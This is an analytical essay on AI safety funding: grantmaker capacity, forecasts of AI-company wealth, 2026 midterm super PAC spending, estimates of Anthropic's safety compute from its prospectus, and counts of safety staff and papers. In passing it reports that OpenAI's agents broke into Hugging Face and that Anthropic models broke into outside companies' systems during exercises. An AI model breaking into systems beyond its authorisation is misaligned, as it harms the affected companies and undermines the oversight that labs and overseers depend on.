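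That observation is at least a year old, and it concerns projects that were ready to start. Grantmakers can increase the number of such projects. Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety at Coefficient Giving, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by pitching research ideas to promising scientists. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major lab and had other job offers. Coefficient Giving quickly gave them seed money, and they started an organisation. Brewer thinks the grant would probably not have happened with fewer grantmakers, in which case there would have been one fewer fundable project a few months later.

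### How far money can create capacity

People who want more safety funding reply that the field's present size doesn't show how much money it could use, because money pays for what the field lacks. The best-documented case is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recalling that it began as a side project of some people connected with a Stanford student initiative. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. At the time of its first cohort, MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

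MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, so many people want to enter the field. It is probably harder to find experienced people to supervise them and run organisations. MATS's funder chose it as an example of success, and even MATS took about seven years to reach its present size. If new organisations grow at that speed, much of the benefit of 2026's grants will come in the 2030s, which is late for a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years.

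Higher pay may work faster. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger salary budgets, and Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. But part of any increase in a salary budget goes to paying existing staff more. If an organisation's salary budget doubles and average pay rises by half, it can employ only a third more people.

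Where the new staff come from also matters. A capabilities researcher who joins Resolution adds to the safety field, but someone who leaves a lab's safety team mostly moves within it. That move can still help if the researcher is then freer to publish or to criticise the lab.

Buying compute is easier than hiring people. Resolution argues that frontier models can now make real progress on alignment theory, so it plans to spend on model output for theoretical work as well as on chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It prefers theory partly because theoretical results can be checked in more ways. Without such checks, reviewing large amounts of AI output would take people a great deal of work. If this approach succeeds, the field could absorb much more money than it could when Favaloro's team looked for projects. Resolution has not yet shown that the approach works, and says it will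 seek larger sums from other donors once it has.

New organisations can at least make ambitious plans quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to 30 to 100 by September 2027. This is good evidence that a large grant can create jobs within months. It is much harder to predict how much those mathematicians, most of them presumably new to the subject, will add to AI safety.

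### Forecasts of new wealth from AI companies

These limits matter more because funders expect far larger sums soon. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) forecast $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth, across all causes. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was then worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations of shares.

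In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might hold $400 billion for charity and spend around 10% of it, or $40 billion, each year. He called both inputs highly uncertain because they depend on the valuations of two volatile companies and on how fast the donors choose to give. An extra $40 billion a year would increase American charitable giving by less than a tenth, but it is about five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

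The 10% assumption looks optimistic. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied to Berger that even the wealthy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The comparison is rough because Reich seems to mean a share of total wealth, while Berger's 10% is a share of money intended for charity. American private foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would be $20 billion.

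Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger's impression is that these accounts pay out about 20% a year on average, but Reich pointed out that some donors could still leave their money there for life.

The OpenAI Foundation's record so far supports the doubters. If it gave away 10% of its $220 billion stake each year, it would give $22 billion a year. By late September 2026, it had approved roughly $750 million in grants, or 0.3% of the stake. It is new to giving on this scale and will probably speed up, but its pace matters because Berger expected it to account for roughly half of the new wealth.

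Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Before the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued that stake at $75 billion to $100 billion. The listing price puts it at the bottom of that range.

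Very little of this is available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. No one has promised a particular percentage to AI safety, though even a small one would greatly increase the field's funding. If donors gave AI safety 5% of Ransohoff's lowest figure, it would receive $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects thirteen funders to give in 2026.

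Other causes will compete for the money, and some can absorb it more easily. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (Center for Global Development, 2026) argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, including on new vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is preparing to expand by securing more of the mobile phones that recipients need to receive transfers. The phones cost about $15 each and are much easier to supply than experienced alignment researchers.

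Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of established grantmakers like his own. Reich has found that rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be highly effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He thinks this is a good reason to give through funders such as Coefficient Giving, though doing so would worsen their staff shortage. To create more places for the money to go, Coefficient Giving will pay to set up new funds in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) asks applicants to show that they could attract and use at least $100 million from other donors.

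### What happens if AI valuations fall

The same forecasts imply that safety funding will depend more on the valuations of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the valuations or revenues of Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs are to fall by about 80% within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Neither estimate is based on a published model, but 10% is high enough for an organisation to consider before signing a long lease.

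At the listing price, the founders' pledge and the public benefit fund are together worth $187 billion. An 80% fall in the share price would leave $37 billion. If the donors spent a tenth each year, annual giving would drop from about $19 billion to less than $4 billion. Donors who sell their shares early would avoid much of the loss, but many employees can't sell yet.

Established funders may not make up the difference. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide much of today's safety funding, also have large investments in AI. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, although they moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025. A crash could therefore hit old and new donors at once, while their grantees were still paying staff hired when funding was plentiful. The collapse of FTX in 2022 did similar damage on a smaller scale.

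One of Chen's commenters suggests that this may be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if the AI companies had crashed. That makes sense if valuations fall because progress has stalled, which would leave more time to solve the safety problems. It makes less sense if they fall because competition has destroyed the labs' profits or, in Chen's example, because a government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival. In those cases, capable systems would still be spreading, with much less money available to study them.

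The dependence also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which relies on Coefficient Giving's grants, to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on frontier AI valuations. A field funded by Anthropic and OpenAI shares would lose money whenever its findings frightened investors. This is more a warning about the future than a description of the present, because Coefficient Giving's money has come mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

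### Fast money in the 2026 elections

The November 2026 US midterms were an early test of spending AI money quickly. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which had received half its money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

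| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41 | 10 |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The other figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

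Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had a little over $20 million left, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Together, those sums are less than half of the group's $125 million fundraising total, which probably included pledges that had not been paid. Brockman withdrew one planned $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested.

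Smaller safety groups also joined in, including Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers and raised $11.7 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that all the safety groups and individual donors together had spent $48 million by mid-October. Counts of AI safety grants probably exclude most of this money, because it came largely from Anthropic and individual donors.

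The industry group's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. The two sides competed most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, but Hashim and Irwin point out that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry may have gained very little from its spending.

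Other results were just as mixed. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, while Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million opposing two candidates, both of whom lost.

It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Democrats won by wide margins, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which would have helped supporters of regulation whatever the super PACs did. Large sums may even have backfired in some races by motivating opponents, as The Straits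 Times' *US midterms* suggests of the year's biggest spenders.

Some donors had goals other than winning elections. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he feared politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich and ruthless group was waiting to attack them. The safety groups may have made politicians more willing to speak by showing that candidates could get money from the other side, even in races the groups lost. No one has measured how many politicians spoke more freely as a result.

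Before Anthropic's listing, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that such money would reach too few organisations. Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and most used similar tactics. New donors would have to either give those groups more than they could use well, which would invite a backlash, or keep their money.

Leicht's example is a draft bill by House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and increased funding for the government's centre for testing AI. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the trade, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety provisions. Leicht liked the bill but admits it would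 probably have failed anyway. He worries that other politicians who care about safety will now be afraid to propose a compromise.

The groups that opposed the bill hoped that waiting would bring a better deal, and the midterms made that look more reasonable. Leicht's point about funding a variety of groups still holds, though. As Leading the Future noted in its reply to Curi, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so safety advocates will need some Republican votes. Public First did worse with Republicans than with Democrats. Leicht wants donors to finance groups with other politics and tactics early. Building them takes time, and many Anthropic employees will be free to sell their shares next spring.

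## What Anthropic's accounts show

Counts of grants leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how much of its research compute went to safety, and in October it opened its accounts to investors. Together, these disclosures allow a rough estimate of its safety spending in dollars. Anthropic seems to be the only frontier lab that has published both.

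### Revenue and costs

American companies must publish a prospectus before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the first such prospectus from a stand-alone frontier lab. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion over the same period, but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, as The Indian Express reported.

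Anthropic's loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, which happened because Anthropic became more valuable. The operating loss, which is the loss from running the company, was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit. Revenue has kept growing since then, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

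The accounts also show that Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending, $9.7 billion with 70% of it on compute, was too low. The Indian Express gives the actual total as $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion (58%) for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI was only about 7% too low on compute, but it estimated $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, which actually cost $5.3 billion. Outsiders seem to estimate a lab's computing bill better than its payroll, which makes spending on safety work harder to measure because much of it is pay.

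### How analysts separate customers from research

Press accounts of the filing give no official total for research compute, so analysts work it out by subtraction. Company accounts sort costs by purpose, and some of Anthropic's compute falls under each of three headings. Cost of revenue is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development covers training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the share of revenue that cloud platforms keep for reselling Claude.

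Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* starts with the whole compute bill. It subtracts the cost of revenue and then an upper estimate for people who use Claude free of charge:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

The result is a minimum, because both deductions are as large as they could be. Cost of revenue may include a few things besides compute, and free users may cost less than $0.64 billion. If free users cost nothing, the result would be $6.57 billion.

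| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

At least 66% of Anthropic's compute went on training, research and internal use, up from about 52% a year earlier. This share could rise while sales grew 14-fold because revenue grew much faster than the cost of earning it. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could presumably have sold more by doing less research.

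Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the costs among training, research and serving. If the same chips serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, Anthropic has to choose how to divide the rent, and that choice could move hundreds of millions of dollars from one row of the table to another. Half-year figures in a prospectus are also normally unaudited, unlike the annual ones.

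### What the 6% and 12% measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, proposed that labs track how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

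Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of the compute used for the part of that research that AI drove. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

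The two percentages together put a limit on how much of the research AI drove. Call that part of the compute *a*, and call the safety share of the remaining compute *s*. Then:

0.12 × *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*) = 0.06

Since *s* can't be negative, *a* can't be more than one half. If AI drove a quarter of the research by compute, the safety share of the rest would be 4%. Anthropic's agents may do relatively more safety work because much of that work consists of small experiments, which are easier to hand over than a huge training run, but this is a guess. The 12% applies to only part of the research, so quoting it as Anthropic's safety share gives twice the real figure.

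Anthropic calls its figures conservative. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says the company counted work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the count leaves out safety classifiers, the separate models that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous requests. Both choices lower the safety share. But Anthropic's own staff decided which projects counted as safety, and no outsider has published a check of their decisions. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures.

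One week is also a small sample, because a lab's mix of work changes as large training runs start and finish. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but they could take far more in the weeks when they are running. Suppose one run occupied a third of Anthropic's research compute in the sample week and then ended, and the other projects shared the free chips in proportion to what they already had. The safety share would rise from 6% to 9% without any change in the company's priorities. A single week therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the safety share, but it can't show whether the share is rising or falling. That would take a long series of such weeks. For now, the only evidence on the trend comes from outside counts of published research, such as *how much of ai labs research is safety*, which found a clear fall in Anthropic's safety share.

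### Turning the share into dollars

Anthropic has not published a dollar figure for safety, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It applies the July percentage to the first half of the year:

6% of $5.93 billion ≈ $0.36 billion in six months

This assumes that the July share was typical of January to June, and that an hour of computing for safety costs as much as any other hour. If safety teams use older chips, their computing would cost less.

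The $5.93 billion also includes some compute that isn't used for research. Anthropic's lawyers and sales staff presumably use Claude too, and some chips sit idle between jobs or until they are repaired. If a fifth of the money went on this compute, the estimate would fall to $0.28 billion.

The omissions are probably larger, and the biggest is pay. Besides compute and sales and marketing, Anthropic had costs of about $5.5 billion in the half-year, much of which must have gone to its staff. If 6% of that also went to safety, it would add $0.33 billion. The true share is likely to be higher because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, as Anthropic pointed out, which leaves more of each dollar for staff.

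Classifiers could add as much again. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a made-up example of a lab that uses 4% of its compute for classifiers. At Anthropic, that share would be $0.36 billion. Whether to count it is debatable, since classifiers also block misuse that falls far short of a catastrophe.

On these assumptions, Anthropic spent between $0.3 billion and a little over $1 billion on safety in six months. The central figure for safety compute alone is equivalent to about $710 million a year. That is more than the $566 million that Manifund's thirteen funders gave in 2025, and nearly two-fifths of the $1.85 billion expected from them in 2026. Adding it to the 2026 total would lower the ratio of planned data-centre investment to safety spending that year from about 400 to 1 to about 290 to 1.

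The comparison with grants needs some care because the grant totals count commitments, whereas Anthropic used the compute within the half-year. The two kinds of spending are also poor substitutes for each other. Grants pay mostly for people at independent organisations, who can publish what they like about any lab, while Anthropic pays for experiments on its own models, which outsiders often can't run at any price.

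Anthropic's ratio is much lower than any of the ratios for the whole field. In the sample week, Anthropic spent nearly $16 on compute for other research for every dollar it spent on compute for safety research.

If safety's share of research stays at 6%, spending on it will rise with the compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. If two-thirds of that went to research, as in the first half of 2026, safety would get about $4 billion a year, more than twice what Manifund expects all thirteen funders to give in 2026. Spending on other research would grow just as fast. Safety could get less than $4 billion, because some of the deals are conditional and Anthropic will probably need to use a larger share of its chips to serve customers so that it can pay for them.

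### Safety's rivals for compute

Reuters reviewed a draft of the prospectus in September. According to The Indian Express's report on that review, the draft gave no total for spending on safety research and described the returns on safety investments as unclear. It also warned that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. The warning means that Anthropic regards safety research as a cost that investors should know about, but it doesn't prove that safety teams are short of resources, because prospectuses list everything that might worry a shareholder.

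Money is surely the least scarce of the three. At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and went through the filing line by line. Six months of safety compute, at $0.36 billion, is about 0.3% of that total. Chips are much harder to spare. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If it had used the safety researchers' chips to serve customers instead, at the same average return, it would have taken in another $2.4 billion. The real figure would probably be lower, because the best-paying customers get served first, but the estimate gives an idea of the pressure on whoever allocates the chips.

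Some of what Anthropic gives up for safety doesn't count as spending. It delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, and it suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its models broke into outside systems. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so stricter enforcement could cost Anthropic more than it spends on safety compute in a year. But much of that rule-breaking may have been unrelated to catastrophic risk.

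### The case for spending the other 94%

Anthropic defends building frontier models partly on the grounds that safety researchers need them. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models, and many ways of studying it require access to the weights. For example, four of Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during exercises that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A much weaker model would probably have failed, and nobody would have learned how a model behaves once it gets in.

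The other part of the defence is about influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. On this defence, if many companies can build powerful AI anyway, a careful one can do more good among the leaders than by standing aside. The company has put this more bluntly: "you can't do safety from second place."

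That line comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic is, given its deals for $500 billion of compute, its heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a new safety policy that drops its earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary and listed costly decisions in the other direction, including strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

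The filing partly supports the critics. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On this reading, the 94% helps create the need for the safety work that the 6% pays for, and each new Claude model gives rivals a reason to move faster.

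The disagreement depends largely on what would happen to the chips if Anthropic didn't use them. Compute is scarce, so other labs would probably rent much of it, and the race would slow down less than one would expect from the size of Anthropic's budget. In that case it matters whether those labs devote more or less than 6% to safety. But Anthropic's long contracts also help suppliers finance data centres that might not exist otherwise, and that part of its spending adds to the race. Nobody has published an estimate of how large that part is.

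The scientific argument is stronger than the one about influence, but it doesn't fully support Anthropic's case. It is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they can also get that access in other ways, as Redwood Research did when OpenAI asked for its help. Neither argument explains why the safety share should be 6% rather than 12%. A lab could double its safety compute by giving up about 6% of its other research compute, which would presumably slow it down a little but still let it stay near the frontier.

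### What other labs disclose

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that OpenAI's 2025 accounts are known only from press reports. Those reports don't give the share spent on safety. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing but put it off until 2027, so a public prospectus may not appear for some time. Its best-known promise about safety compute, 20% for one team, dates from 2023 and doesn't measure what the team received.

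OpenAI's recent publications are about capabilities. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released several years of data on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and proposed that labs use the measure to agree on common limits. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic responded with its own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which notes that labs rarely share such data. The two curves help outsiders follow progress, but neither includes information about spending on safety.

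Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed companies that publish accounts, but their research and development totals also cover products such as phones, headsets and rockets. Even a published safety percentage would be hard to convert into dollars without separate budgets for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI. Applying Anthropic's 6% to any of these labs would be guesswork, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety and may well spend a larger share on it than its rivals do.

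In the fuller disclosure that Dean and Larsen describe, a lab would publish every two weeks or so how it divided its compute among customers, classifiers, capabilities research, other research and idle chips. A log of each job, with its owner, the chips it used and the data it ran on, would support those totals. The lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as having no effect on capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the label was fair.

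They define safety work more strictly than Anthropic does. They count any work that makes AI noticeably more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, whereas Anthropic excluded work from its safety total only when the safety and capability benefits were equal. Under their rule, Anthropic's safety share might be lower than 6%.

They want an independent auditor to check the figures, because a lab that has promised to limit capabilities research would be tempted to relabel it or move it to somebody else's computers. With extra safeguards, they think an audit could keep the error to about 6%, even if a lab were trying hard to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose of verifying that a lab has cut capabilities research from about two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but too coarse for measuring safety spending. If the error is a share of all compute, it is larger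 than the total compute Anthropic's safety researchers used in the sample week.

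## Counting people and papers instead of money

Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's safety spending only because the company published the share of its compute that it uses for safety. For other labs and for universities, analysts mostly count staff and publications. People list their jobs on LinkedIn, and papers include authors' names and an abstract that a computer can use to sort them by topic.

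A count of staff leaves out the compute those people use and the research done by AI agents, which by Anthropic's estimate lead about a quarter of the company's AI research. A count of papers doesn't include work that labs keep private, which is a serious gap on the capabilities side. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and 80 of that year's 95 notable models, from all kinds of developers, came out without their training code, according to Stanford HAI.

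### McAleese's estimate for four companies

McAleese's separate estimate for company safety teams in 2023 uses a simple formula:

safety spending = people on the safety team × median salary × 2

The doubling covers everything an employer pays for besides salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30%, and offices, travel and some computing add more. McAleese chose two as a rule of thumb after looking at the tax returns of two non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

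| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million to $15 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9 million to $20 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2 million to $32 million |
| Conjecture, a small start-up | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million to $5.5 million |

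Multiplying the middle of each team's range by the cost per person gives a total of $30.5 million. McAleese used a model that carries the ranges through the calculation and got $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the lowest and highest figures in the last column would give a wider range, $12 million to $73 million, but the four guesses are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. The table also has a small error. Under the doubling rule, Anthropic's cost per person should be $720,000, which would add about $3 million to the total.

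In 2023, $32 million was about two-fifths of what the three main funds gave. McAleese still thought the figure was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI surely spends much more on compute than a non-profit like Redwood.

### The same method in 2026

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives newer team sizes. When the labs declined to give figures, Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai to investigate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000 people, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic.

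Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), staff who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" who might work on safety. It probably also missed people, because public data shows only roughly who does what at a lab. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but wouldn't supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety work is spread across all its key teams, which is a fair objection to counting job titles but also makes its claim hard to check.

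Earlier counts used narrower definitions and found far fewer people.

| Lab | Aschenbrenner, early 2023 | McAleese, 2023 | McAleese, September 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 7 | 5 to 20 | 15 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | 10 to 20 | 5 to 20 | 30 | not given |
| Anthropic | 20 to 30 | 10 to 40 | 40 | 119 |

Anthropic's safety staff may well have grown between September and March, but is unlikely to have tripled. McAleese's 2025 figures cover teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judged partly from what they publish, so most of the gap probably comes from a difference in definition.

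Recent pay for safety staff is harder to establish, so the simplest rerun keeps McAleese's highest cost per person:

373 × $600,000 ≈ $224 million a year

That is seven times the 2023 estimate, though part of the rise comes from Glass.ai's broader definition. The same calculation gives $71 million for Anthropic alone.

The earlier calculation from Anthropic's accounts put its safety compute at about $710 million a year, ten times the estimated cost of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found. If pay had tripled since 2023, those staff would cost $214 million, still less than a third of the compute bill. McAleese's multiplier would have to be about 18 instead of two to cover both staff and compute, or about ten if Anthropic had twice as many safety staff.

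The compute figure is only an illustration, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous amount for the old multiplier to still hold. McAleese took that multiplier from non-profits when the cost of a safety researcher was mostly salary and office space. At a frontier lab in 2026, the chips probably cost more than the people, and a headcount doesn't measure how many chips each person gets.

### Counting the whole field

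McAleese has also estimated how many people work on AI safety worldwide. The 2022 estimate was 400 full-time equivalents, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimate was about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in other work.

McAleese searched for relevant organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and then used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations and the non-technical list has 45. They include non-profits, companies, university groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which appears on both lists, with 50 technical staff and 25 others.

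Readers found both overcounting and undercounting. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. However, an academic pointed out that many people work on safety in ordinary university departments, or in Chinese institutes, that don't call themselves safety organisations. McAleese accepted that the count covers people at organisations that specialise in safety, so the number of people doing safety research is probably higher.

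The growth in these figures is more informative than their size. In McAleese's data, technical staff grew by about 21% a year, whereas safety grants, counted consistently, grew 2.4 times between 2024 and 2025. Some of that money was for later years, and some will pay for higher salaries and compute, so there is no reason to expect staff and grants to rise together. The staff count also predates nearly all the hiring that the large 2026 grants will pay for.

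### Where the 100,000 capabilities researchers come from

A common comparison is between 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 safety researchers, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. It seems to come from a March 2023 blog post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). Aschenbrenner noted that 30,000 people had attended the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021 and thought it plausible that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning in total. The 300 came from a then-recent estimate of full-time technical safety researchers, and McAleese's estimate for 2022 is the same.

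The 100,000 is a guess, and nothing in the post explains how 30,000 attendees become more than three times as many researchers. That year's conference was online, so attending was cheap, and an attendee could be a student or an engineer who came to learn. More importantly, most people in machine learning don't work on frontier models. A statistician who predicts crop yields is a capabilities researcher only in a very loose sense, while the 300 are a narrow group of specialists. The ratio may give a fair impression of how unusual it was to work on alignment in 2023, but it doesn't measure how many people were making frontier AI more capable.

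*Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* also makes a more useful comparison, between alignment staff and total staff at two companies. OpenAI then had about seven people working on how to align systems smarter than their supervisors, out of about 400 employees. Anthropic had perhaps 20 to 30 people on alignment and interpretability out of somewhat more than 100, so its share was more than ten times OpenAI's. In Glass.ai's figures for 2026, safety staff make up no more than 3.4% of the four labs' employees, which means there are at least 28 other employees for each safety worker. Many of the others work in sales, law or product support, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is presumably lower.

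### Safety's share of AI papers

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives about 2% for papers at the top machine-learning venues and says most of the rest focus on building more powerful systems faster. That last claim would be a poor description of AI research as a whole. About a tenth of English-language AI articles concern medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and a paper on reading X-rays does very little to bring superhuman AI closer.

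The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has made the most systematic count of AI safety articles. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, often based on keywords, for recognising safety articles. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time and used them to label a much larger set of articles. They then trained a classifier on that set to sort all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database.

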